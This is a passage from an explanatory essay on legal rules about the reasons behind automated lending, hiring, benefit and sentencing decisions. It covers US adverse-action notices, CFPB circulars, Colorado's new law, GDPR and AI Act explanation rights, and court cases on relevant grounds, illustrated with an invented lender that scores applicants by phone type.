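Opinions about a factor may also depend on how much accuracy is lost by excluding it. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026), 777 Americans considered automated decisions about mortgages, jobs, health insurance or prison sentences. Some had to choose between accuracy and fairness, with options ranging from a system that strongly favored brunettes but was otherwise correct to one that didn't favor brunettes but gave highly incorrect results. In the mortgage scenario, 75 percent chose one of the two options that put accuracy first.

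This supports the lender less than it seems to. Hair color is even less relevant to a mortgage than a phone is, but the brunettes stood for bias in general, and nobody said that hair color helped to predict anything. The choice was also very lopsided, because a system whose results are highly incorrect would be unfair to almost everyone, and Bosri and colleagues found that participants often treated unfairness and inaccuracy as the same problem. People who refuse to make a system highly inaccurate to stop it favoring brunettes might well accept the $50 or so per loan that dropping the phone would cost.

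### Prejudice and self-interest

If people accept a factor because it seems to reveal character, they may accept some factors because of prejudice. Kiviat's respondents used words such as "unstable" and "transient" to explain why a lender could consider how often someone had moved. "People with cheap phones are irresponsible" would be easy to recognize as a reason, but it would also be a prejudice against the poor. Some people in Nyarko and colleagues' study had read nothing in favor of the tool that considered gender but still preferred it, and 55 percent of them mentioned that women commit fewer crimes. That is true, but people who believe a false stereotype find it just as easy to see a factor as relevant. None of these surveys measured how prejudiced the respondents were, so they don't show how often prejudice leads people to accept a factor.

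The recognition requirement can avoid this problem if it only rules factors out, because a popular prejudice then wouldn't entitle a lender to use a factor. But prejudice can also make people reject a good factor. An applicant who looks down on renters might refuse to believe that a record of paying rent on time counts in a renter's favor.

The surveys are even less informative about whether people disadvantaged by a factor judge it differently, because respondents generally didn't know whether they would gain or lose. Bosri and colleagues found that members of minority groups were less willing than others to accept automated decisions about prison sentences, but not about mortgages. The difference was small and could be due to chance, and it concerned automation in general, not any particular factor. Job applicants rate a procedure as less fair after a rejection, so borrowers with cheap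 phones are probably less happy with the phone factor than everyone else.

Suppose the lender asked its applicants and found that 60 percent of those with expensive phones accepted the factor, but only 20 percent of those with cheap ones did. If the groups were the same size, the overall figure would be 40 percent. That average would not show how few of the people the factor counts against accept it, and they are the people the recognition requirement is meant to protect. Both groups' answers might also reflect their own interests. To limit this, the lender could ask whether the type of phone should count without saying which types lose points, although most people would probably guess.

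## What do laws on explaining refusals require a decision-maker to say?

Applicants can object to the phone factor only if they know that the lender used it. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 law against discrimination in lending, usually gives people who are refused a loan the right to know the reasons. The CFPB sets out the details in Regulation B and publishes an official commentary on how lenders should apply it.

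### True reasons within 30 days

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the part of Regulation B on refusals, requires a lender to tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A refusal normally has to be in writing. The lender can either include its reasons or tell the applicant that she may ask for them, in which case she has 60 days to ask and the lender has 30 days to reply. A lender that does not want to discuss phones could choose the second option and hope that few applicants ask.

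The requirements are weaker in some cases. A business with revenue of more than $1 million a year gets written reasons only if it requests them in writing, and a lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can meet all the requirements orally. An applicant who accepts a worse offer also loses the right to an explanation. If the invented lender offered her $2,000 when she had asked for $5,000, it would owe her a notice only if she didn't accept the smaller loan.

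A lender must give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. "You scored 52 and needed 60" is not enough, even if true, because the lender can't just cite its scoring system or internal standards. The CFPB commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored or considered. If an application passes the scoring system but a loan officer refuses it, the reasons must come from the officer's review.

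Regulation B doesn't fix the number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. If a model uses many factors, four reasons may leave out most of the explanation. Suppose an applicant misses the pass mark by 8 points because she lost a tenth of a point on each of 80 factors. Any four of them account for only 0.4 points, or 5 percent of the shortfall. A letter listing four of them would be accurate, but she could improve on all four and still be refused.

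The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that she hadn't lived at her address for long enough. But it must name every principal reason, even one like "age of automobile", whose relationship to creditworthiness "may not be clear to the applicant". The commentary requires lenders to disclose such factors, but not to justify them or stop using them. The law on notices therefore requires lenders to give their true reasons, whether or not the applicant would recognize them as relevant.

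### The applicant's letter

The lender can find the principal reasons for refusing the invented applicant by comparing her points with the average for applicants just above the pass mark.

| Factor | Her points | Average just above the pass mark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment record | 20 | 21 | −1 |
| Debt relative to income | 18 | 19 | −1 |
| Time in job | 10 | 9 | +1 |
| Type of phone and email address | 4 | 12 | −8 |
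| Total | 52 | 61 | −9 |

She fell furthest behind on the phone and email address, so the lender has to name that factor. The letter below also assumes that the lender got her repayment record from a credit bureau.

> Dear Applicant,
>
> Thank you for applying for a loan. We are unable to approve your application.
>
> We use a scoring system that gives each applicant points for several kinds of information. You did not get enough points. The principal reason was:
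>
> - Type of phone and email address
>
> We also used a report from [name, address and toll-free number of the credit bureau]. The bureau did not make this decision and cannot tell you the reasons for it. If you write to the bureau within 60 days, it will send you a free copy of your report. You can dispute anything in the report that is wrong or incomplete.
>
> [Statement that federal law prohibits discrimination in lending, with the name and address of the agency that supervises this lender]
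>
> [Name and address of the lender]

The letter follows one of the official samples in CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, a copy of the regulation's model forms. The sample gives four reasons for an imaginary refusal, including "type of occupation". An applicant might find that almost as puzzling as a reason based on her phone, since the sample doesn't mention which occupations score badly.

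Her repayment record and debts were both slightly worse than average, so a lender that always lists three or four reasons might add them to the letter. But improving both wouldn't have got her the loan, and if the letter listed them next to the phone, she could easily conclude that she had a debt problem.

The CFPB also lets the lender compare the applicant's scores with the average for *all* applicants, which could produce a different list of reasons. Suppose those averages are 25 points for repayment record, 21 for debts, 10 for time in job and 8 for the phone and email address. They could be higher than before on the first three factors because many applicants pass easily, and lower on the last because plenty of reliable people own cheap phones. She would then score 5, 3, 0 and 4 points below average, so her repayment record would come first. The lender would still have to mention the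 phone, but it could choose the method that put a more respectable reason at the top. Which reason counts as the "principal reason" therefore depends partly on whom the lender compares the applicant with.

### When the information came from someone else

The letter mentions the credit bureau because of a different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). This act covers consumer reports, which companies such as credit bureaus sell to decision-makers and which contain information about a person. It applies to employers, landlords and insurers as well as lenders. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, any of them that takes an adverse action based even partly on such a report must notify the person affected.

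The notice is mainly about where the information came from. It must name the company that supplied the report and mention the rights to a free copy and to dispute errors. According to the Federal Reserve's instructions for bank examiners, a company can give the notice orally, in writing or electronically. If the decision-maker used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, normally no more than four. But those factors explain the bureau's score, not the lender's decision, so the CFPB doesn't accept them as a substitute for the reasons ECOA requires.

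The FCRA paragraph is the longest in the invented applicant's letter, although the information it concerns lost her at most a point or two. She might spend an afternoon checking her credit report for mistakes, but even if the bureau corrected one, her phone score would still be 4.

The lender doesn't have to give her an FCRA notice about the phone data, because it collected the data itself when she used its website. If it had bought the data from an outside company that wasn't a credit bureau, she could ask in writing what kind of information it had received. The act therefore gives her more rights over information others hold about her than over what the lender infers from her own visit.

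Outside lending, the FCRA is often the only such law that applies. A landlord who turns someone away because of a criminal record report has to name the screening company but doesn't have to say which entry mattered. Knowing the company's name would help someone like Catherine Taylor, who needed to discover that a report described someone else, but it does little for a person whose report is correct and who thinks the landlord gave weight to the wrong things.

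In January 2026, two job applicants sued Eightfold, whose software scores candidates for employers, arguing that its scores are consumer reports under the act. If they are right, candidates could see the information behind their scores and dispute errors in it. The CFPB issued a circular in 2024 on background dossiers and algorithmic scores in hiring but withdrew it in May 2025, according to the agency's *Withdrawn Guidance*.

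### Does an odd factor need a fuller explanation?

Regulation B is much older than machine learning, and lenders weren't sure what it required when they used complex models. The CFPB addressed this in two circulars, which explain its reading of the law to other agencies that enforce it. Circular 2022-03 was about models that nobody can explain. According to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, a lender can't excuse a failure to give reasons by saying that its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand.

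A lender that can't work out why its system refused someone can't write a lawful notice, so it shouldn't use that system to refuse people. A law about disclosure therefore indirectly limits which systems a lender may use, though a lender could meet the requirement with any technique that reliably identifies the factors behind a refusal. A lender using the four-line score can easily identify them.

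The second circular is closer to the applicant's complaint. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with lenders that use the checklists on the sample forms, which contain familiar reasons such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The CFPB considered it unlawful for a lender whose model relies on something unfamiliar to tick whichever box comes closest. For example, if a lender turned someone down because its model counted her profession against her, it couldn't write "insufficient projected income", even if it believed that the profession mattered because of what people in it earn.

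The invented lender might face the same temptation. It could argue that cheap phones indicate low savings and write "insufficient financial reserves" in the letter. The applicant would find this reason much easier to accept than the true one, but it would mislead her, because the lender never looked at her savings and she might have plenty.

The circular also called for more detail when a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops or what she buys. In 2008, for example, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that CompuCredit had reduced people's credit because they used their cards at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs. Under the circular, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason, and the lender would likely have to mention the type of shop, its location or the type of goods. By the same reasoning, "type of phone and email address" might not be specific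 enough, and the applicant's letter might have to name her phone's operating system and her email provider.

The law firm Skadden (2024) objected that this set a higher standard than the CFPB's own forms. The forms let a lender tell an applicant that her history of paying on time "was not satisfactory" without listing any payments. No reason on the forms is as detailed as the location of a shop. Skadden also expected the CFPB to use the notice rules to put more pressure on lenders that rely on unusual data, especially data from monitoring consumers' behavior.

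The objection is only partly right, because the demand for accuracy wasn't new. The instructions in the CustomsMobile copy of the appendix already warn lenders against "simply checking the closest identifiable factor". If a lender considers references only from banks, it has to write "insufficient bank references", not the form's broader "insufficient credit references". A lender that ticks a box about income when its model used the applicant's profession breaks that older rule too.

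The demand for detail does seem to go further than the regulation, whose text doesn't require lenders to describe unfamiliar factors more fully than familiar ones. The CFPB argued that precise reasons matter more when a lender uses data that applicants may not expect because it isn't "intuitively related to their finances". This argument is sensible up to a point. An applicant who reads "purchasing history" can't guess that the problem was spending at a nightclub, whereas one who reads "late payments" can usually remember which bills she paid late.

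So for a time, US lenders had official guidance to describe a factor differently depending on whether people would see its relevance. The CFPB stated that the circular didn't address whether lenders may use any particular factor, and that other laws, including the ban on discrimination, might prohibit the use of some.

### The withdrawal of the circulars

On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars (Federal Register, 2025). It said that it wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, that it was cutting back its enforcement, and that nobody had a strong enough claim to rely on the old documents. It also said that many of the documents went beyond the law, but didn't claim that either circular did. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

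The withdrawal didn't change what lenders have to put in a notice. The circulars never had the force of law, as the CFPB acknowledged when it issued them. The act, the regulation and the commentary still require specific and accurate reasons, and the warning against ticking the closest box was still in the appendix in August 2026. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2025) advises lawyers that they can still use the withdrawn documents in lawsuits. A judge who found the reasoning in Circular 2022-03 convincing in 2024 has no obvious reason to find it less convincing now.

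A lender's chance of being caught may have changed more. The CFPB announced that it would limit its enforcement to what the law strictly requires and leave more to other federal agencies and the states. A lender that writes "insufficient financial reserves" when the real reason was the applicant's cheap phone is already hard to catch, because the applicant has no reason to doubt the letter. Catching it requires comparing letters with the model that produced the decisions, which an agency can do far more easily than a borrower.

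The CFPB has also narrowed what people can do with a true reason once they have it. On April 22, 2026, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, it removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and declared that ECOA doesn't provide for disparate-impact liability, which is liability for a rule that harms a protected group more than others, even if the lender didn't intend it to. The change took effect on July 21, 2026, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress by GAO, the government's auditor.

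The change doesn't affect the notice, but notices are meant partly to help people detect discrimination. Suppose the applicant learned about the phone factor from her letter and then found that it excluded twice as many Black applicants as white ones. Under the old regulation, she could have argued that this effect was itself a violation unless the lender could justify it. Under the new one, she would need to show that the lender meant to discriminate, for instance by using phones as a stand-in for race.

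Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the CFPB over the change on October 29, 2026. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second such lawsuit.

### Colorado's new law

Some states are making their own rules. Starting January 1, 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to consequential decisions about lending, jobs, housing, insurance, education, health care and essential public services. This makes it much broader than ECOA, though it largely exempts insurers that comply with a separate Colorado law, as well as many health-care organizations. A company has to follow it if an automated system "materially influences" the decision, meaning that the system's output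 is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Such a decision is still covered if a person signs off on it.

People have to receive a notice before a company uses such a system, although a prominent link on a website is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to send her three things:

- a description, in plain language, of the decision and the system's role in it
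- a simple way to ask for more, including the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used
- an explanation of her rights to correct the data and have a person review the decision

This list doesn't include the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a Denver landlord uses a scoring program and rejects a tenant because of her phone. She would learn that a program had scored her, and could find out that it used "device data", "rental history" and "income", but she wouldn't necessarily learn that her phone was the reason she was rejected. Unless "the system's role" turns out to include the reasons for its output, a rejected tenant in Colorado will be told less about the reasons than a rejected borrower anywhere in the country.

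The law does require that the person who reviews a decision have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the system's output. The reviewer must also be trained, look at the underlying evidence, have the authority to overturn the decision, and not simply defer to the system. The tenant would need the same information to argue her case, but she has to ask for a review without knowing what to complain about, and the company has to offer one only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

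A rejected tenant can correct a record that lists the wrong phone, but this right won't help her if the data are accurate, and the law doesn't require companies to correct "opinions, predictions, scores". The law also gives reviewers no standard for judging whether a factor should count. One reviewer could decide that a phone is a silly reason to reject a tenant, while another could confirm the decision because the phone predicts missed rent.

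Colorado's law appears to add less for the loan applicant. A lender that sends her a federal notice doesn't have to send a second one if the first also meets the state's requirements. The lender could meet them by adding a short statement about the automated system and her rights. She would then know the true reason and could also ask for a human review, which would leave her better off than under either law alone.

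Only the state's attorney general can enforce these requirements, so the tenant can't sue the landlord under this law. A company normally gets 60 days to correct a violation before facing a lawsuit. The law also orders the attorney general to adopt rules by January 1, 2027, clarifying what the notices must contain and how companies should describe a system's role. If the rules let a company describe that role as "our system produced a score that we considered", people will learn very little.

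### The European right to know how

In European law, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract. Even then, the person affected can usually demand human review, give her own view and contest the result. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

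Companies could once avoid explaining a refusal if one calculated the score and another made the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, calculates scores and sells them to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information, arguing that its formula was a trade secret and that the bank had made the decision. The bank didn't know how the score worked. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA could therefore owe her the explanation the bank couldn't give.

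In February 2025, the court said more about what an explanation must contain, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of which personal data the check had used and how. Telling her how much changes in her data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. If a company claims that the explanation would expose a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the customer's interests against the company's.

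Under this judgment, the invented lender might have to write: "You received 4 points for your phone and email address. With an iPhone and a paid email account you would have received 12, and we would have approved the loan." In the United States, the lender could just name the factor. The European explanation is more useful to an applicant deciding what to do next, but she also learns from it exactly how to game the score.

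These GDPR rights depend on the decision being solely automated, so the more a bank's staff genuinely weigh a score against other evidence, the weaker the applicant's claim to an explanation under Article 15. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills this gap by giving people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers significant decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, even if a person makes the final choice. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

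Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for systems used in lending. The proposal would also delay the article that defines which systems are high-risk. Article 86 depends on that definition, so it may be of little practical use to borrowers until the definition applies.

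None of these European provisions requires the lender to show that a phone is a good reason to refuse a loan. "The decision's main elements" could be a phone and an email address, and an explanation can be clear and meaningful even if every reader finds the rule it describes absurd.

### Judging the reasons in the letter

Selbst and Barocas say an explanation can show respect for the person, help her do something about the decision, or let her and others judge whether the decision rests on a good basis. The refusal letter serves the first purpose reasonably well and the second to some extent, since she could borrow a better phone. Selbst and Barocas are mainly concerned with the third, because knowing what a rule is doesn't tell anyone whether it is justified.

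They think people usually fill this gap with intuition. A reader accepts "late payments" as a reason because she can think of a story that connects them with default, and objects to "type of phone" because she can't. Lawmakers seem to have relied on this when they made lenders give reasons. It probably worked well enough in the 1970s, because people chose most of the factors and chose ones that seemed to make sense.

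Machine learning weakens this method of checking. Lenders use it partly because it finds patterns nobody would have thought of, so the patterns that add most to what a loan officer already knows often seem odd. If applicants and regulators reject whatever they can't make sense of, they will reject real discoveries. Trusting a factor because it sounds sensible is at least as dangerous, and the pneumonia model that misjudged asthma patients is an example.

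Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how they built a model as well as how it works. The invented lender would have to record why it defined failure as three missed payments, which factors it tried and dropped, and whether anyone investigated the link between phones and default. It could also record what happened when it tested the score without the phone. Most applicants wouldn't read these records, but a regulator, journalist or consumer group could use them to learn that using the phone saves about $50 per loan, or that nobody had checked.

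A lender could object that this is a lot of paperwork for one factor among many, and it might reveal more to competitors than any refusal letter does. Even with the documentation, two people who agree on every fact in it could still disagree about whether $50 per loan is a good enough reason to turn away people with cheap phones.

The argument counts against any version of the recognition requirement that relies on first impressions. It is weaker against a version based on what the applicant could reasonably accept after thinking it over, but the law doesn't currently entitle her to enough information to do that thinking. A US lender can lawfully tell her nothing about the factor beyond the words "type of phone and email address". To decide whether her phone is a fair reason to refuse her, she would at least need to know how much worse people with such phones repay, why the lender thinks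 they do, and what it would cost to leave the phone out.

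## Where does the law require the grounds themselves to be relevant?

Public bodies in England must consider relevant factors and ignore irrelevant ones. A council that breaks this rule acts unlawfully even if it explains its reasons fully and honestly. If the invented applicant had asked an English council for a hardship loan and the council had refused her because of her phone, she could have asked a court to overturn the refusal on the ground that her phone was irrelevant.

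Lawyers usually trace the rule to a 1947 case about a cinema in the English town of Wednesbury. The council let the cinema open on Sundays only if it kept out children under 15, and the owners sued. The judge, Lord Greene, illustrated an irrelevant reason with the example of a teacher dismissed because she has red hair. The owners lost because the council could properly consider children's welfare. Lord Greene added that courts could strike down a decision so unreasonable that no reasonable authority would have made it.

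### Who decides what is relevant

In *Padfield* (1968), dairy farmers in south-east England complained about the price they were paid for their milk. The agriculture minister had the power to send such complaints to a committee but refused, partly because people would expect him to act if the committee agreed with the farmers. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that he could use the power only for the purposes Parliament created it for, which did not include avoiding embarrassment. The judges inferred those purposes from the statute. The minister then sent the complaint to the committee, which sided with the farmers, but he still declined to change the price.

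Later courts have sorted considerations into those that officials must take into account, those they must ignore, and those they may consider if they wish. Officials also decide how much weight to give each consideration, as long as the result isn't irrational. For the hardship loan, the council would presumably have to consider the applicant's need and ignore her political opinions. If the statute told the council to consider whether people could repay, it might well be free to consider her phone, because the phone helps to predict repayment. She could then win only by showing that using it was irrational.

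Neither the affected person nor the public decides what is relevant. In 1997 the House of Lords heard the case of two boys who had murdered a toddler. The home secretary had set their minimum term after receiving petitions and newspaper coupons from hundreds of thousands of people who wanted a long sentence. The court ruled that he should have ignored the petitions and coupons.

US courts apply a similar rule to federal agencies, whose decisions they can set aside as "arbitrary" or "capricious". In the leading case, *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court listed several ways an agency can act arbitrarily, including relying on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider and ignoring an important part of the problem. The Court ruled against the agency in that case, which had done the second. The agency had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, arguing that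 carmakers would choose belts that people could detach, but it never considered simply requiring airbags.

### Blunt tools in Houston

The US Constitution also bans irrational decisions by government, including states and cities, but this standard is much easier to meet. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas applied it to a scoring system in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). Houston's schools rated teachers with software that compared their students' progress on standardized tests with the state average. The software divided the gap by a measure of statistical uncertainty, and teachers who scored below −2 got the worst rating. A teacher whose students fell 3 points short would get that rating if the uncertainty was 1.4 points, for a score of −2.14, but not if it was 1.6, for a score of −1.88. The school district aimed to retain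 no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

The teachers argued that the scores were biased against people who taught certain kinds of classes, swung widely from year to year, and were often inconsistent with other measures of good teaching. The judge held that even if all this were true, it wouldn't matter, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools which may produce only marginal results". One of the teachers' own experts had accepted that the scores correlated with teachers' effect on test results.

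The judge relied on cases from other states that had gone further. In Florida, teachers had lost a challenge to a system that rated some of them on tests in subjects they didn't teach. A Tennessee judge had suggested that a truly irrational measure would be one that rated teachers by the test scores of students in Arizona or by whether Nashville's baseball team had a winning season. By this standard almost any statistically relevant factor is acceptable, and a public lender could certainly use the phone.

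The Houston teachers had more success arguing that they had no way to check their scores. The software company treated its method as a trade secret, and the district didn't verify the results. The district also wouldn't promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because that meant paying to rerun the whole analysis and might change everyone else's score. The judge allowed this claim to go to trial. He noted that the company could keep its secrets, but the district might then have to stop using the scores to dismiss teachers. Education Week (2017) reported that the district settled in October 2017, agreeing to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop dismissing teachers on the basis of "unverifiable" scores. The teachers were thus protected from scores nobody could check, but a district could still use an equally crude formula if it was transparent.

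### Agencies that don't know their own grounds

A similar case arose in Arkansas over the system that recorded an amputee as having no foot problems. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) reports that the residents who sued had lost an average of 43 percent of their home care after the state replaced nurses' assessments with an algorithm. When the algorithm's author checked one woman's case by hand during the trial, he found a mistake that the agency had missed. A federal judge stopped the state from using the system until it could explain its decisions. A state judge later stopped it because the agency hadn't explained, when it consulted the public on the change, that software would replace human decision-makers. Both judges ruled on procedure, although the obvious complaint was that the system ignored facts about people's needs.

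Calo and Citron argue more broadly that officials who buy a system they don't understand weaken the case for letting them decide at all. Congress and the courts let agencies make so many decisions because agencies are supposed to have expertise and respond flexibly to individual cases, and these officials give up both. They also can't tell whether the system relies on something the law forbids them to consider.

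Cary Coglianese and David Lehr have defended some government uses of machine learning, partly by arguing that somebody always has to set the system's goal. Calo and Citron doubt that such a goal resembles the guidance Congress is supposed to give officials. A goal also does little to limit the grounds of a decision. A council could set its software to predict missed payments, as its statute required, and the software could still base its predictions on phones.

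A 2026 case involved officials who used a ground of their own. In April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants to scholars, writers and institutions, worth over $100 million. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body, had used ChatGPT to find projects that involved diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). According to Reader Supported News, in *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*, they never gave it their definition of DEI. ChatGPT labelled an anthology of short stories about the Holocaust by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union as DEI.

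Under the law that created the grants, one of their purposes is to support work that reflects the "diversity and richness" of American culture, including minority cultures. DOGE therefore penalized some projects for a feature that Congress had named as a reason to fund them. The plaintiffs in *Am Council of Learned Socs. v. McDonald* (2026) alleged, among other things, that officials had relied on factors Congress didn't allow.

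In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge McMahon (2026) ruled for the plaintiffs in May on other grounds, holding that the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection and that DOGE had no authority to make them. The government had argued that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. According to the Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*, McMahon rejected this argument because ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". If other courts agree, the rules on proper grounds will still bind an agency when it lets software choose the grounds.

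### A score that is relevant for some purposes

Judges have to sentence people on relevant grounds too. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His COMPAS score indicated a high risk of new crimes, and the judge mentioned this when ruling out probation. Loomis received six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. He appealed, arguing that the score was secret, that it was based on what groups of other people had done, and that it took his sex into account.

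Justice Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, wrote for the state's supreme court that a judge misapplies the law by relying on "clearly irrelevant or improper factors". But a defendant has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge did so. That is hard when the method behind a risk score like COMPAS is secret, and the two sides in the case couldn't agree on how COMPAS used sex.

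The court let judges use the score to help decide whether to send a low-risk offender somewhere other than prison, or how closely to supervise someone on probation. They can't use it to decide how severe a sentence should be, because a forecast of future crimes isn't evidence of how much punishment someone deserves for a past one. Judges must also have other reasons that would support the sentence without the score. Under this approach, whether an accurate score is relevant depends on the decision being made.

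The limits didn't help Loomis. The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the supreme court accepted this. A judge who gives the score too much weight could say the same, and it would be hard to prove him wrong.

The court also allowed the use of group data, as long as the score doesn't decide the case alone. Bradley reasoned that men commit new crimes more often than women, so a tool that ignored sex would give inaccurate scores for both. Loomis had not argued that the score violated equal protection, though that might have been a stronger claim.

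### Tests that measure the job

Private employers in the United States have no general duty to choose people on relevant grounds, but the Supreme Court created a limited one in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had kept Black employees in the lowest-paid department of a power plant in North Carolina. On the day in 1965 when the federal ban on job discrimination took effect, it began requiring new employees in every other department to pass two general aptitude tests as well as have a high-school diploma. In North Carolina, 34 percent of white men had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. White employees without diplomas were already doing well in the higher-paid departments.

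The Court ruled that an employer can't use a requirement that shuts out many more Black applicants than white ones unless it is related to the job, even if the employer meant no harm. Congress wrote a version of this rule into law in 1991.

"Job-related" has a technical legal meaning, distinct from whether a test looks like the job to applicants. Federal guidelines from 1978 let an employer rely on a study showing that people who score well on a test also do well at work. A balloon-popping game could therefore be job-related in law even if it seemed absurd to everyone who played it. If the game rejected people of every race and both sexes at the same rate, the employer wouldn't have to show that it measured anything, because the law requires relevance as a way to detect and prevent discrimination.

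In April 2025, President Trump weakened even that requirement by ordering federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unintended discriminatory effects. The order couldn't repeal the 1991 law, so workers can still sue.

### Pensions and longer lives

A relevant ground can still be unlawful. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power made its female employees pay 14.84 percent more into their pensions than men with the same salary, because women live longer on average and so collect their pensions for longer. Nobody disputed the statistics, and most people would have seen why they mattered to the cost of a pension.

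In *Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that requiring women to contribute more than men for the same monthly pension, because women live longer on average, was illegal sex discrimination. Many women die younger than the average man, and those women had paid more without getting anything for it. The Court reasoned that the law protects individuals, so even a true generalization about women can't justify treating a particular woman worse. The employer argued that equal contributions would force men to subsidize women, but every group plan contains such subsidies. For instance, people in poor health, who tend to die early, subsidize people in good health.

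*Manhart* and the Wisconsin case treat very similar statistics in opposite ways. Bradley thought that counting sex made COMPAS fairer by making it more accurate, whereas the Supreme Court thought accuracy was no defense. The courts were applying different laws, but neither asked whether the people affected could see sex as relevant. *Manhart* also gives little help to the loan applicant. Its reasoning about individuals would seem to protect a reliable borrower with a cheap phone, but the Court applied it to sex because Congress had put sex on a short list of forbidden grounds, and no such list includes phones.

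### Excusing a death in the family

Car insurance comes closest to having a law against factors that seem irrelevant. Since the early 1990s, US insurers have used credit scores to set prices, because people with low scores make more claims. State laws had long treated a price as fair if it matched the customer's expected cost, and regulators agreed that the scores worked, but their use still led to five congressional hearings and at least 17 state investigations. *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (Kiviat, 2019) examines more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings from these debates.

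Lawmakers kept asking why the scores predicted claims. Insurers suggested that people who are careless with bills are also careless behind the wheel, and most lawmakers could accept higher prices for carelessness. But an insurance commissioner from Arkansas suggested that someone on the minimum wage has to file a claim for a $500 dent that someone with savings may pay for herself. If that was the reason, insurers were charging people more for being poor.

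An actuary objected that insurers can't explain why any factor works, since even past accidents don't cause future ones. Kiviat found that lawmakers mostly wanted a plausible story rather than scientific proof of a cause, and that they used words such as "logical" and "common sense".

Lawmakers also asked how people came to have low scores. A Michigan legislator complained that his grandparents would pay more because they had paid cash for everything and had hardly any credit history. Georgia's insurance commissioner wanted to know why a bank's failure to report how much a customer owed counted against her. Like the people in Kiviat's later survey, lawmakers disliked a score that treated people who ignored their bills the same as people who had lost their jobs.

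Their main solution was a list of exceptions. A model law that 29 states adopted in whole or in part tells insurers to make allowances for "extraordinary life circumstances", including:

- a serious illness or injury
- the death of a spouse, child or parent
- divorce
- identity theft
- losing a job involuntarily for three months or more
- military deployment overseas

The list includes some things people choose, such as divorcing and joining the army, because lawmakers didn't think people deserved to pay more for insurance as a result. Some states also stopped insurers from counting each loan inquiry separately when a customer was comparing mortgages.

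None of this makes the scores more accurate. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers and excuses 50 of them from a $400 surcharge. If the surcharge matched their expected claims, the insurer has to recover $20,000 elsewhere, or $20 per customer. Lawmakers accepted that cost, but only a few states banned the scores entirely. A ban would also have taken discounts away from people with high scores. When Oregon voters seemed likely to approve a ban in 2006, the industry spent $5 million campaigning against it and changed public opinion.

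The exceptions cover single events that a customer can prove with a letter. They are much less help to people whose scores are low because of low pay or a history of discrimination, although some lawmakers also raised those causes.

### Europe limits the data for loans

US credit law developed differently. *Credit Scoring in the United States* (Kiviat, 2019) describes an early points system that gave applicants 7 points for being white, 4 for being Hispanic and 0 for being Black. Congress responded in the 1970s by banning the use of race, sex and some other traits. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the detailed rules, favored "statistically sound" methods over loan officers' judgment. A statistically sound system may even consider an applicant's age, as long as age doesn't count against anyone 62 or over. A US lender that avoids the forbidden traits therefore mainly has to show that its factors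 predict repayment, which the invented lender can do.

The European Union's Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit requires lenders to base their check of whether someone can repay on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other "financial and economic circumstances". Member states had to apply it from November 20, 2026. The information must also be necessary and proportionate to the loan. Lenders can't use sensitive data, such as health records, or information from social networks.

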